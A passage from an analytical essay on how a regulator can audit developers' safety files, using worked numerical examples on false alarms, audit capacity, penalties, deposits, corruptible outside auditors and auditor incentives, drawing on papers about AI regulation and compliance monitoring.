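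Raising the miss rate by 10 percentage points hurts the regulator about as much as raising the false-alarm rate by the same amount. Honest developers lose nothing when auditors miss more fabrications, but they each lose an average of 3.6 at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and 9 at a rate of 0.2.

Many penalized developers are innocent. Suppose auditors check 100 files, 25 of them fabricated, with a false-alarm rate *a* of 0.2. They catch 15 of the fabrications but also condemn 15 of the 75 genuine files, so half of the condemned developers did the work. Even when *a* is 0.1, more than a third did.

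False alarms can also push an honest developer into fabrication. Suppose auditors condemn one genuine file in ten on average, but three in ten from a small developer whose real records are messy. At an audit rate of 0.24, this developer expects a payoff of 19.2 from testing and 26.4 from fabricating a file, because invented records can be tidy.

Stricter auditing usually catches more fabrication, but it also accuses more honest parties. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the audit method is inherently uncertain. Privacy law can oblige an AI company to remove a person's data from a trained model, and an auditor can check the removal only with statistical tests. The paper models an auditor who runs several tests and declares a violation if any one fails.

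Suppose each such test catches a real violation 20 per cent of the time and wrongly fails a compliant company 5 per cent of the time. We chose these numbers for illustration. If the errors are independent, four tests give a detection rate of 0.59 and a false-alarm rate of 0.19, which is just enough to make the audit worthwhile for our regulator. The difference between the rates is largest at nine tests, when it reaches 0.50. With seventeen tests, the auditor catches nearly every violator but also fails 58 per cent of compliant companies, and the audit is no longer worth doing even if the extra tests are free.

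The regulator has to bind itself to act on the auditors' verdicts as well as to order the audits, even when this means punishing developers it believes are innocent. If a binding audit rate leads every developer to test, every file the auditors condemn is genuine. The regulator knows this and would rather approve the file and gain 10. With *a* at 0.1, it would want to overrule its auditors whenever fewer than one file in 19 was fabricated. But if developers expect it to overrule the auditors, the audits won't deter fabrication.

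### What a passed audit proves

A passed audit should make the regulator more confident in a file, but not certain. In the base case, 108 of the 120 audited files pass, and 8 of those are fabricated. A passed audit therefore lowers the chance that a file is fabricated from 16.7 per cent to 7.4 per cent.

The chance of fabrication before an audit matters as much as the audit itself. If a complaint from a former employee had raised that chance to 30 per cent, a passed audit would lower it to about 15 per cent. This is roughly the chance the regulator assigns to an ordinary unaudited file, so a file that has passed an audit can deserve no more trust than one that was never audited.

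A second audit reduces the doubt only if it can catch what the first one missed. If auditors miss fabrications through bad luck, a file that passes twice has a 3.1 per cent chance of being fabricated. But if auditors always catch the crude 60 per cent of fabrications and never catch the skilful 40 per cent, any fabrication that passes the first audit will also pass the second, and the chance stays at 7.4 per cent. A second auditor should look at different evidence, for instance by asking the laboratory for its invoices after a colleague has examined the test results.

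When *a* is 0, an exposure proves fabrication, but a pass is inconclusive. Tests can also be one-sided in the other direction. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer who keeps a worker on probation and can't commit to future tests. A bad worker can make an effort to fake good results, and the need to deter this limits how much the employer can learn at a time. In equilibrium, the employer nearly always uses a test that can produce only passes, which lead to hiring, or only failures, which lead to dismissal. An employer who could commit would keep the same test throughout the probation, even when almost sure about the worker.

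### Tests that allow for falsification

Regulators can also design a test expecting people to cheat on it. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) uses vehicle emissions as its main example, because carmakers have fitted "defeat devices" that make cars run cleaner in tests than on the road. In the paper's model, the regulator commits to a test and wants to approve only cars that meet a legal standard. The carmaker wants every car approved and can secretly falsify what goes into the test, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie.

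Suppose approval is worth 50, the legal standard is a score of 0, and each point of falsification costs 10. If the pass mark is also 0, a car with a true score of −4 will pass, because its maker spends 40 to gain 50. If the regulator raises the pass mark to 5, all the legal cars pass and no others do. The maker of a car below the legal standard would have to spend more than 50, and so gives up, while the maker of a car with a true score of 2 spends 30 to falsify the score and passes.

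Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification because it gets more compliant products approved without helping noncompliant ones. They prove that an optimal test has to induce it. A test that gave all compliant cars the same high chance of approval when their makers reported truthfully would tempt makers of cars just below the standard to cheat.

If falsification is cheaper, or the scale of scores is shorter, the regulator can't keep out every bad product. Suppose the highest possible score is 3. The maker of a car at −1 can falsify its way to that score for 40 and come out 10 ahead. To stop this, the test has to give a car that honestly scores −1 a one-in-five chance of approval, which is also worth 10. When falsification is cheaper still, the test must also reject some compliant cars, because guaranteed approval at the top score would tempt the makers of very dirty cars to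 falsify. When falsification is free, no test of this kind gives the regulator any information.

A safety file is close to that last case. Productive falsification works because a lie costs more the further it is from the truth, whereas fabricating a safety file costs 2 however little testing the fabricator has done. Raising the pass mark would only lead the fabricator to report a better number. Productive falsification suits physical tests of the product, but even there it is hard to combine with auditing, because an auditor who punished all falsification would punish makers of compliant cars for doing what the test was designed to make them do.

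Whether to raise the pass mark also depends on how developers respond. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) compares applicants who can only misrepresent themselves with applicants who can actually improve. Each must pass two tests. If applicants can only misrepresent themselves, the best policy is to set both pass marks above the true requirement and give the tests in a fixed order. If they can only improve, the pass marks should match the requirement, and giving both tests at the same time ensures that whoever passes is qualified. If the tests are separate, a bank could buy liquid assets for a liquidity test and sell them before a test of its borrowing. A safety regulator faces both responses, so a higher pass mark might keep out some exaggeration but would also create unnecessary work for developers who test honestly.

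### Requirements that a finite sample can enforce

Even a regulator that tests the product itself sees only a limited number of results, and an unsafe product can do well by chance. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator of AI services can still keep every non-compliant provider out of the market without losing any compliant one. Their regulator can observe a service's behaviour but not its inner workings. It charges an entry fee and offers licences whose value to the provider depends on the test results.

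Suppose the fee is 20, and a service complies if it fails less than 10 per cent of the time. The regulator runs ten tests and grants a licence worth 57 if all ten succeed. A service that fails 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of passing all ten, so its provider expects to receive 19.9, which is less than the fee, and does not apply. The provider of a service that fails 9 per cent of the time expects 22.2 and pays the fee. Ten tests cannot reliably distinguish these services, but the fee can separate them because each provider knows its own service's failure rate and must risk its own money on the result.

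This works only for some requirements. Singh and colleagues prove that suitable licences exist only if the set of non-compliant services includes its boundary and any random mixture of non-compliant services is also non-compliant. A single limit on the average failure rate meets the mixture condition, since mixing two services that fail too often gives another that fails too often.

A checklist of requirements may not meet this condition. Suppose a service must fail less than 10 per cent of the time for both men and women. One model fails 4 per cent of the time for men and 14 per cent for women, and another does the reverse, so neither complies. A provider that sends each user to one of the two at random, with equal probability, fails 9 per cent of the time for both groups, so it complies. But the mixture's expected payoff from any licence is the average of the two models' payoffs. If both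 models would lose money on every licence, so would the mixture. The regulator must therefore shut out a compliant provider or let in a non-compliant one. A cautious regulator could treat all such mixtures as non-compliant, but it would then knowingly reject compliant providers.

The result assumes that the evidence comes from the service and that providers respond rationally to expected profit. A provider that could invent the ten results would always have a clean run. These licences could therefore replace some of the judgement in reading test results, but an audit is still needed to establish whether the tests took place.

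### A price for each claim

A safety file contains many claims, and some are more tempting to fake than others. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) let an institution choose a separate audit rate for each claim. Auditing a claim adds an expected penalty to the existing burden of faking it. This penalty equals the chance of detection multiplied by what the applicant would lose if caught.

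In one worked example, a rejected loan applicant needs one more point to qualify. Earning a credential would cost 0.6, inflating income 0.3, and overstating assets 0.2. Being caught lying costs a further 2, including the loss of the loan. If the lender detects 5 per cent of false claims about either income or assets, the expected cost of lying is 0.4 for income and 0.3 for assets, so the applicant lies about assets. If the lender detects 40 per cent, those costs rise to 1.1 and 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

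By the paper's formula, lying is no better than earning the credential once the lender detects 15 per cent of false incomes and 20 per cent of false asset statements, so the lender doesn't need to go as far as 40 per cent. Asset statements need the higher rate because they are easier to fake.

By the same reasoning, a regulator can check less of each safety file. Suppose the genuine evaluation consists of a security test that costs 13 and staff training that costs 7, and a developer can fake either for 1. Faking the test saves 12 and faking the training saves 6. With *d* at 0.6 and *a* at 0, the regulator has to check the test in 13.3 per cent of files and the training in 6.7 per cent. It still opens one file in five, but checks one claim in each instead of two. It should avoid checking both claims in the same file, because a developer who had faked both would pay only one penalty.

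Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that more auditing can do harm when audits make mistakes. Under their assumptions, the institution's decisions are most accurate at the lowest audit rate that deters faking. Applicants cheat if the rate is any lower, and if it is higher, the institution only condemns more honest applicants. If the rate keeps rising, honest applicants eventually stop applying.

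The audit game has the same three ranges. Suppose *a* is 0.3 and the regulator can commit to an audit rate. Developers fabricate if it audits less than 40 per cent of files, test if it audits between 40 and 67 per cent, and leave the market if it audits more, because an honest developer then expects to lose more than 30 from false accusations. In the middle range, each additional audit costs the regulator money and risks losing a sound product. The regulator gets 7.6 per file just above 40 per cent, 6.4 at 60 per cent and nothing above 67 per cent.

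This qualifies the earlier advice to set a compulsory minimum well above the best guess. That margin was cheap because the false-alarm rate, *a*, was 0. With *a* at 0.1, doubling the necessary audit rate from 24 to 48 per cent costs the regulator another 0.96 per file and each honest developer another 3.6. A margin is still better than setting the minimum too low, but a legislature should know the false-alarm rate before deciding how large to make the margin.

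### Heavy penalties or frequent audits

The regulator can deter fabrication equally well with rare audits and a heavy penalty or with frequent audits and a light one. Older economists of crime often recommended the heavy penalty, which looks cheaper because it requires fewer audits and a larger fine adds no cost.

An honest developer's expected loss from false alarms is (*e* − *f*)*a* / (*d* − *a*), which does not depend on the penalty. With *a* at 0.1, this loss is 3.6 whether the penalty is 100 or 250. Fewer innocent developers are condemned under the heavier penalty, but each of them loses 2.5 times as much.

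That matters because a loss of 300 may bankrupt a small company, and then its staff, customers and creditors suffer too. Suppose this wider harm grows with the square of the developer's loss and is 22.5 when the loss is 150. The table assumes that *a* is 0.1 and that the regulator has committed to the lowest audit rate that deters fabrication.

| Penalty *F* | Audit rate | Honest developers condemned per 1,000 | Loss to each | Regulator's cost per file | Wider harm per file | Total |
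|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 24 | 150 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 1.50 |
| 150 | 18% | 18 | 200 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 250 | 12% | 12 | 300 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 1.56 |
| 550 | 6% | 6 | 600 | 0.24 | 2.16 | 2.40 |

A regulator that considered only its own costs would choose the heaviest penalty the law allowed. If the wider harm is also counted, a penalty of 150 is the best of the four. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove more generally that a private firm prefers the harshest penalty and the least detection when it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who counts that harm audits more and punishes less.

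They also find that when harm grows with the square of the loss, the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on how tempting it is to cheat. The same is true in the table, where all the costs in the last three columns would double if fabrication saved 36 instead of 18, and a penalty of 150 would still be best. A regulator that finds that cheating is more tempting than it thought should audit more and keep the penalty the same.

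Another weakness of heavy penalties is that some developers can't pay them. If a start-up has only 20 to lose besides its approval, deterring it takes an audit rate of 51 per cent instead of 24, however large the fine. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when people differ in this way, a single audit rate deters those with the most to lose, and that it can be sensible to tolerate some cheating by the rest. An audit programme has therefore not necessarily failed if nearly bankrupt developers still fabricate evidence.

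The regulator in our example has a weak incentive to avoid false accusations, because each one costs it only 10 but costs the developer 150. Compensation would correct this if anyone could tell afterwards which condemned developers were innocent. An appeal is one way to find out, but repeating the audit makes a poor appeal. If a developer pays the penalty only when its file fails two independent audits, the false-alarm rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but the detection rate also falls, from 0.6 to 0.36. The difference between the two rates is then 0.35, which is too small for a regulator without commitment to find audits worthwhile.

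Appeals work better if honest developers can produce something that fabricators can't, such as the tested prototype or a technician who remembers the work. If appeals clear 80 per cent of the wrongly condemned and only 5 per cent of fabricators, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.02 and the detection rate only to 0.57. Leaving aside the cost of the hearings, this reduces the fabricated share from 21 to 18.5 per cent and an honest developer's expected loss from 3.6 to about 0.7.

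## Limited audit capacity and repeated submissions

Appeals take up auditors' time, which we have so far assumed is unlimited. Real agencies have a fixed number of trained people, so suppose ours can carry out at most 15 audits a year.

### How many files 15 audits can cover

Deterring ordinary developers takes an audit rate of 20 per cent, so 15 audits are just enough for 75 files. If 100 files arrive, the regulator can audit only 15 per cent of them. A fabricator then expects to lose 0.15 × 90 = 13.5 from audits, which is less than the 18 it saves by fabricating, so every developer fabricates. The regulator anticipates this and refuses every file. A law requiring a 21 per cent audit rate would change nothing, because the regulator couldn't carry out the 21 audits.

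The regulator might try to make up for the missing audits by refusing some of the files it can't audit. Suppose it refuses half of them at random. Each developer then has a 42.5 per cent chance of losing an approval worth 50, whether or not it tested. The refusals lower the expected payoff from testing and from fabrication by the same 21.25, so fabrication is still better by 4.5.

Refusals can help only by driving developers away. In one equilibrium where this happens, 25 of the 100 developers stay out of the market, and a quarter of the other 75 fabricate. The regulator audits 15 files and approves only one in four of the unaudited files. Developers who submit gain nothing on average, which is why some stay out. The regulator gets 22.5 for the year, compared with 250 if there had been only 75 developers to begin with.

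### Cheap fabrication and the number of files

Cheaper fabrication raises the audit rate that the regulator needs, so the same staff can cover fewer files.

| Cost of fabrication *f* | Required audit rate | Files that 15 audits can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 150 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 90 |
| 2 | 20% | 75 |
| 0 | 22.2% | 67 |

Cheaper fabrication can also increase the number of files submitted. At an audit rate of one in ten, a concealer that pays 11 for a fabricated file will submit it only if approval is worth at least 18. If the file costs 2, approval has to be worth only 9, so fabricating evidence becomes worthwhile for more products. The number of honest files may rise too, because language models help small developers who did the tests but couldn't afford someone to write them up.

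Suppose the regulator can do 15 audits. If *f* falls from 11 to 2, the required audit rate rises from 10% to 20%, and 60 files require 12 audits. If *f* stays at 11 but the number of files rises from 60 to 100, they require 10 audits. The regulator can handle either change alone, but both together require 20 audits, which exceeds its capacity.

### Why there may be no warning

A regulator that can't commit to an audit rate sees the same results from its audits until it runs out of auditors.

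| Files a year | Audits needed | Fabricated share | Audits that expose a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 in 10 |
| 60 | 12 | 1/6 | 1 in 10 |
| 75 | 15 | 1/6 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 20, but only 15 are possible | all | 6 in 10, if the regulator still audits |

When developers submit 100 files in a year, they may notice the shortage of audits before the regulator does. If the regulator audits 15 files that year and approves every file it doesn't expose as fabricated, it catches 9 fabrications and approves the other 91 files. It loses 2,775 that year, after gaining 250 in an earlier year with 75 files.

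A regulator that always used its full capacity would have even less warning, because its audits would find nothing until the number of files passed 75. Spare capacity is the better indicator. At 60 files, a regulator that needs 12 of its 15 possible audits to keep fabrication in check can see that it has room for only 15 more.

### When enforcement uses up the auditors

The limit of 75 depends on every audit taking the same time, whatever it finds. Suppose that developers contest each exposed fabrication, which occupies the auditors for as long as two more audits. If nobody fabricates, the regulator can still audit 15 of 40 files, or 37.5 per cent, and no developer has a reason to start. If every developer fabricates, the average audit takes as long as 2.2 ordinary ones. The regulator can then audit only about 7 files, or 17 per cent, and developers gain by fabricating. Both outcomes are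 self-sustaining, so a regulator that looks well staffed can be overwhelmed if enough developers expect it to be.

Economists have studied this problem in taxation. In *Tax Riots*, Phelan and Bassetto (2004) gave conditions under which a scheme with a limited number of audits has one equilibrium in which households report truthfully and others in which they hide income. In the published version, Bassetto and Phelan (2008) proved that the tax scheme that standard methods identify as optimal has an equilibrium in which households under-report their incomes because they expect others to do so.

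Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, propose to remove the bad equilibrium by giving enforcement an order of priority. In our example, the regulator could divide the 40 files into four batches of ten and commit to auditing three files from each batch in turn. Even if all three audits of the first batch exposed fabrications, they would use only 9 of the 15 units of capacity. The first batch therefore faces an audit rate of 30 per cent whatever the others do, and its developers test. Its audits then use only 3 units, leaving 12 for the second batch, which is more than enough, and 9 for the third. The fourth batch has 6 units, enough for two audits even if both expose fabrications, and for a third if neither does, so its audit rate is also above 20 per cent.

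By this argument, no developer can rely on the number of other developers to protect it. But the argument requires each batch to trust the earlier batches to reason correctly, and Chassang and colleagues make their claim for settings without behavioural frictions. The participants who played thieves and inspectors in the laboratory experiments described earlier reasoned less reliably than the argument requires.

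### What a developer learns from not being audited

A developer that submits a new version of its product every year sees how often the regulator audits it. After several years without an audit, the developer may conclude that the regulator can't do one.

*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm and an inspector who meet repeatedly. The firm doesn't know which of two types the inspector is. A constrained inspector can audit only at a fixed low rate. A functioning inspector chooses between low and high effort, and high effort makes an audit more likely but not certain. The firm's type is also hidden. Some firms always comply, and the others violate the rule when they gain from it. Both sides see whether an audit took place and whether it found a violation, and the relationship ends if it did find one.

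A missed audit makes it more likely that the inspector is the constrained type, but it provides no evidence about the firm's conduct. A clean audit shows that the inspector was able to carry one out and makes it more likely that the firm always complies.

In one of Lukyanov's numerical examples, the constrained inspector audits 2 per cent of the time, and the functioning inspector audits 20 per cent of the time with low effort or 80 per cent with high effort. The firm at first thinks the two types equally likely. If it also knows that a functioning inspector would choose high effort, it expects an audit with 41 per cent probability. This probability falls to 15 per cent after one missed audit and to 5 per cent after a second. A firm that considers only the current period violates once the probability is below 22 per cent, so one missed audit is enough to make it violate. A clean audit after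 the two missed ones would raise the probability to 51 per cent.

The firm has become surer that it faces the weak type of inspector, though neither type has become weaker. Lukyanov calls the result a capacity trap. All firms that respond to incentives violate, so an audit would probably find something, and a functioning inspector has every reason to try its hardest. But the firm can't see this effort, so it doesn't restore deterrence, and each further missed audit makes the firm more confident that the inspector is weak.

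The trap therefore differs from the earlier commitment problem, in which the regulator was able to audit but lost interest when it expected to find nothing. Here the regulator already wants to audit, so a promise to try harder would not help. It has to show that it can audit, by completing audits that firms can see.

Lukyanov proves that, under several conditions, a long enough run of missed audits leads to the trap in every equilibrium. The constrained inspector must audit less often than a functioning one that makes little effort, because otherwise a missed audit might be a sign of little effort. The constrained inspector's audit rate must be too low to deter violations, and the highest rate must be high enough to deter them. An audit must be worth its cost when violation is certain, and the inspector must not be too confident that the firm always complies.

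The theorem guarantees the trap only after a long run of missed audits, which limits its relevance to real agencies. The run is far longer than the one or two missed audits in the calculation above because the theorem allows for any behaviour by a functioning inspector before the trap, including low effort. In the same example, 61 missed audits in a row are enough if both sides value the next period half as much as the current one. The number rises to 575 if they value it 90 per cent as much, and to 9,892 at 99 per cent. With one chance of an audit per quarter, even 61 would take 15 years. These are upper limits, and firms may start violating much sooner. But the theorem doesn't show that the trap is likely, and a clean audit can interrupt the run at any point.

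Lukyanov also compares two inspectorates that audit equally often on average, one with a higher minimum rate and the other with a higher peak. After a run of missed audits, firms expect more audits from the first, because the lowest rate they can believe it has is higher. Under further conditions, the higher minimum also reduces total losses. In the worked example the reduction is less than 0.2 per cent over two periods, so the comparison gives little reason to move staff around. It better supports protecting a minimum number of audits in years when money is short.

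### Tests spread over time

The regulator could also keep a product on a provisional licence while it gathers evidence. Cetemen and Dilmé model an employer who keeps a worker on probation but cannot commit to future tests, and they show when probation is worthwhile.

The employer learns from a test only if good and bad workers produce different results. A stronger test distinguishes them better, but it also gives a bad worker more to gain by imitating a good one. If that gain exceeds the cost of imitation, the bad worker imitates, the results are the same for both types, and the employer learns nothing. The employer must therefore keep the test weak enough that the gain doesn't exceed the cost.

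In an example with the paper's numbers, a worker gains 1 from being hired and loses 1 from being fired, and a bad worker loses 1.6 a year by imitating a good one. A test that identifies both types equally fast must then take at least 15 months on average. If the bad worker lost half as much by imitating, the test would have to be half as strong and would take 30 months.

Waiting also costs the employer something, so testing can be pointless when imitation costs little. With these payoffs, and an employer who gains 1 from hiring a good worker and loses 1 from hiring a bad one, probation is worthwhile only if imitation costs more than four times as much per year as waiting. This threshold is 1 when waiting costs 0.25, and the employer tests. It rises to 2 when waiting costs 0.5, so the employer hires or fires at once, based on what it already believes. More generally, the threshold rises in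 proportion to the cost of waiting.

Cetemen and Dilmé prove this within a restricted class of strategies, and they assume that the employer must hire after a pass and fire after a failure. Their result still suggests fairly clearly that if developers can easily keep up a convincing set of false records, a regulator learns from a long trial period only if its tests are gentle, and it can use gentle tests only if delay does little harm. The design of the test also determines which developers wait longer. Looking only for failures identifies bad products early and makes good ones wait longer, while looking only for clear successes makes the bad ones wait longer.

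### Deterrence that outlasts a conviction

A missed audit weakens deterrence, and a publicised conviction strengthens it for a while. The 2017 working-paper version of *Residual Deterrence*, by Dilmé and Garrett, lists several studies that found this. American bread makers reduced their mark-ups after prosecutions for price fixing, and paper mills polluted less after the authorities fined nearby mills. Drink-driving fell after police crackdowns and stayed lower for some time after the crackdowns ended.

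Dilmé and Garrett (2019) explain the pattern by the cost of starting to inspect. An agency that moves into a new field has to hire specialists, do research and coordinate its staff. Once it has paid for this, continuing is cheaper than stopping and starting again, so the agency keeps inspecting even when few firms offend. Firms know this, so after a conviction they expect inspections to continue. As time passes without another conviction, they think it increasingly likely that the agency has stopped, and offending returns to its old level.

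Suppose that in our example starting up adds 1.5 to the cost of an audit. An idle regulator would then begin auditing only when the fabricated share reached (3 + 1.5) / 18, or 25 per cent, while one already auditing would continue until the share fell to 16.7 per cent. Without the start-up cost, the two thresholds would be the same. This calculation ignores what each side expects to happen later. Dilmé and Garrett's model includes those expectations, and there too the lingering deterrence disappears as start-up costs shrink.

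A regulator with few auditors could use this by concentrating on one part of an industry, publicising its findings and then moving on. But in the main model, the agency wants convictions. If it cares only about deterrence, in some equilibria it never inspects, because nobody would respond to a conviction. The deterrent also depends on a conviction that people notice, so an agency doesn't benefit from it if its audits find nothing.

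### Companies that adapt to the schedule

Regulators increasingly ask for reports throughout a product's life, which gives companies time to learn how the audits work. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate a company that reports a performance figure in each of 12 rounds. An auditor checks some rounds and raises an alarm if the reported figure differs from the true one by more than sampling error could explain.

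The simulation tests five audit rules against five kinds of misreporting. Three of the rules fix the audit dates in advance: a single audit, an audit every third round, or four audits on randomly chosen dates. The fourth rule audits every third round and also rejects reports based on too small a sample. The fifth starts with occasional audits and switches to auditing every round after a suspicious gap appears. The simulated companies misreport by submitting old figures, adding a constant 5 percentage points, choosing the best of several estimates, shrinking the sample while inflating the figure, or inflating only in rounds without an audit.

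All five rules failed against the company that knew the audit dates and was honest on those days. The rule that steps up after a suspicious gap never did so, because no audit found one. Four rules also failed against the company that shrank its sample. With 1,000 cases, an exaggeration of 5 points stands out, because sampling error can explain only about 3 points. With 100 cases, it can explain almost 10. Only the rule with a minimum sample size caught this company, and it did so at the first audit, but it would also condemn an honest company that was small.

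Keeping the audit dates secret made a large difference. When the auditor published the odds of an audit but not the randomly chosen dates, in all 30 simulations it caught a company that inflated every report. It also caught a company that tried to guess the dates and reported honestly only on those.

Burnat and Davidson assign no payoffs and compute no equilibrium, so their results don't show which kind of misreporting a company would choose or which rule is best. The data are synthetic, and their auditor always learns the true figure, which real auditors rarely do. The failures are still informative because they follow from the rules themselves. If a company knows that nobody will check a report, checking the others carefully won't deter it from inflating that one.

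### What each remedy costs honest developers

Random selection is the simplest protection against developers that adapt, provided the regulator draws the files after submission. But it doesn't add audit capacity, and it audits honest developers at the same rate as fabricators. If auditors condemn one genuine file in ten, the regulator needs to audit 24 per cent of files, so 15 audits are enough for only 62 submitted files.

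Risk scoring lets the same staff cover many more files. In the earlier example, where a warning sign appeared on half of all fabricated files and one in ten genuine ones, a regulator that could commit to its policy needed only about four audits per 100 files, so 15 audits would cover almost 375 files instead of 75. But fabricators may learn to avoid the sign. If only a fifth of fabricated files carried it, the regulator would have to audit every flagged file, and 15 audits would cover 150 files. If the proportion fell any further, auditing only flagged files could no longer deter fabrication.

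Risk scoring concentrates losses on honest developers who happen to look suspicious. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, an honest developer whose file is flagged loses about 6.2 on average, and the others lose nothing. The average over all honest developers is 0.6, compared with 3.6 under random selection. But if files are flagged for a short track record or clumsy English, the same kind of developer bears the losses every time.

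A submission fee doesn't make testing more attractive relative to fabrication, because honest developers and fabricators both pay it. It reduces the number of files, but the ones it removes may be the honest ones. If approval of a product is worth 25 and the audit rate is 15 per cent, a developer who tests the product gains 5 and one who fabricates the file gains 11.75. A fee of 6 would deter only the developer who tests.

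A fee works better as a way to pay for audits. With 100 files, the regulator is five audits short. Those audits would cost 15 in total, so a fee of 0.15 per file would cover them, which is tiny compared with an honest developer's gain of 30. The fee solves the shortage only if the money goes to audits and there are qualified people to hire. If there aren't, the regulator needs audits that take less staff time, which new verification technology may provide.

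A returnable deposit is more useful when auditors are scarce. If every developer deposits 50 and loses it if an audit finds that its file is fabricated, the total penalty rises from 100 to 150. The required audit rate falls to 15 per cent, so 15 audits are just enough for 100 files. The regulator already holds the deposit, so a fabricator can't avoid losing it by going bankrupt, as it could with a fine. Honest developers get the deposit back, but tying it up for a year costs them 4 at an interest rate of 8 per cent, and a small company may be unable to raise it.

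The compulsory six-month wait described earlier would let the staff cover the most files, since 15 audits could then cover 450, but it delays honest developers who could have finished their tests sooner.

The regulator could instead limit submissions, for example to one file per developer each year. This would stop a company from flooding the regulator with variants of the same product. But an honest company with three products would have to wait two years to submit the last one, and a dishonest company could get around the limit by registering two more companies.

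A limit on the total is harder to evade but more expensive. If the regulator accepts only 75 of 100 developers, the 25 it turns away lose a gain of 30 each, or 750 in total, while the limit saves five audits that would have cost 15. The regulator also has to choose the 75 before anyone starts testing. If it waits for all 100 files, discards 25 at random and audits 15 of the rest, each developer still faces a 15 per cent chance of an audit when it decides whether to test, so it fabricates.

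## When a third party does the audit

A regulator that has too few auditors, or that may lack the necessary expertise, can hire auditors from outside. According to *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), audits that give direct evidence about an advanced AI system's risks are the most expensive kind and probably require the sort of experience people gain at companies such as OpenAI and Google. Delegation can also help commit a government to auditing, as with the audit office whose costs the government covered regardless of what it found.

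But an outside auditor has interests of its own. The regulator loses 30 when it approves a fabricated file, while the auditor loses nothing unless someone penalizes it. An auditor that signs a report without doing the work saves the 3 that an audit costs, and one that pleases the developer may also get next year's contract.

### Auditors who look away

Suppose half of the auditors look away and the regulator can't tell which ones. The detection rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A regulator that can't bind itself needs a rate of at least 0.4 for audits to be worthwhile, so trust collapses. In this example, trust survives as long as no more than a third of the auditors look away. A regulator that can bind itself can still deter fabrication when half of them do, by auditing just over 40 per cent of files.

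These figures assume that the regulator assigns auditors at random. If developers choose their own, every fabricator will choose an auditor who doesn't check the evidence, and the chance of exposure will be zero however many files the regulator sends for audit. Honest developers may choose the same auditors, who never raise false alarms and can charge less because they do no work. Careful auditors would then lose honest customers too.

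An auditor that starts out honest may also take a bribe to stay silent after finding fabricated evidence. A heavier penalty for fabrication raises the largest bribe a fabricator would pay. With a penalty of 100, exposure costs the fabricator 150, counting the lost approval, so it would pay up to 150 to avoid being exposed. If the regulator raises the penalty to 250, the fabricator would pay up to 300.

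*Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) studies collusion between an agent and an auditor when nobody can commit to auditing. It finds that the auditor can be useless if others can compromise its independence fairly easily, even when sanctions on fraud are very stiff.

Our example shows one way this can happen. Suppose every auditor who finds a fabrication takes a bribe of 75 to keep quiet, half of what exposure would cost the developer. An audit then costs a fabricator 0.6 × 75 = 45 on average instead of 90, so the bribes would deter fabrication if the regulator audited more than 40 per cent of files. But audits no longer stop any bad product, so a regulator that can't commit to auditing in advance has no reason to spend 3 on one. It stops auditing, and a heavier penalty doesn't change that.

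Khalil and Lawarree derive the cost of collusion from the risk of later detection. Suppose a second check uncovers one corrupt bargain in five. When it does, the developer loses the 150 after all, and the auditor loses its business. On average, the auditor's silence is worth 0.8 × 150 = 120 to the developer and costs the auditor a fifth of the value of its business, so no bargain can benefit both if the business is worth more than 600. With a penalty of 250 for fabrication, this threshold rises to 1,200. If the second check uncovered half of all bargains, the threshold would be 150 at the original penalty.

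An extra penalty for bribing the auditor has the opposite effect from a heavier penalty for fabrication, because the developer owes it only if it paid a bribe. A penalty of 300 on the executive who paid the bribe would reduce the required value of the auditor's business from 600 to 300. Khalil and Lawarree's model similarly supports the audit reforms of their time, which focused on penalizing chief executives in cases of audit fraud.

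### Rewards for catching fabricators

A flat fee gives an auditor no financial reason to look hard. Paying the auditor a reward for each fabrication it exposes reduces fabrication but can't end it, as the earlier example of an audit office showed. A reward of 30 would cut the fabricated share from 16.7 to 8.3 per cent if the auditor also shared the regulator's losses.

A private auditor who cares only about money gets 30 from each exposure, the same as the loss the regulator avoids. The fabricated share therefore stays at 16.7 per cent, and only a larger reward would reduce it. Rewards also tempt auditors to exaggerate, especially when there is little real misconduct to report.

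Bova et al. call such rewards "Adversarial Incentives" and examine how AI companies adapt to their auditors. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 companies. An auditor can invest in good tools, which detect unsafe development 60 per cent of the time. Without them, it detects nothing. Investing leaves the auditor 1 unit worse off. Companies race to bring a new technology to market and can go faster by neglecting safety. Each company sees whether its auditor has invested before deciding how to behave. The model is most relevant when society would prefer companies to be safe but they are safe only if their auditor has invested.

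Bova et al. recommend an alternative, "Vigilant Incentives", which pays every auditor but takes the money back if the government finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows an auditor's payoff when companies adapt to it and each payment is 1.2.

| Auditor's choice | Companies' response | Paid only for catching a company | Paid unless it missed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in good tools | Safe | −1 | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 |
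| Don't invest | Unsafe | 0 | 0 |

An auditor with good tools deters companies from unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody and never recovers its investment. Under the second scheme, the auditor is paid for this deterrence, but one without good tools misses the unsafe behaviour and has to return the money.

Bova et al. simulated auditors and companies that copy whichever of their peers do better. When auditors were rewarded for catching unsafe companies, they stopped investing and companies stayed unsafe. With the alternative, many auditors invested but some did not, partly because companies sometimes drift into being safe whatever their auditor does. An auditor then earns 1.2 without investing and only 0.2 by investing, so auditors cut back and unsafe behaviour can return.

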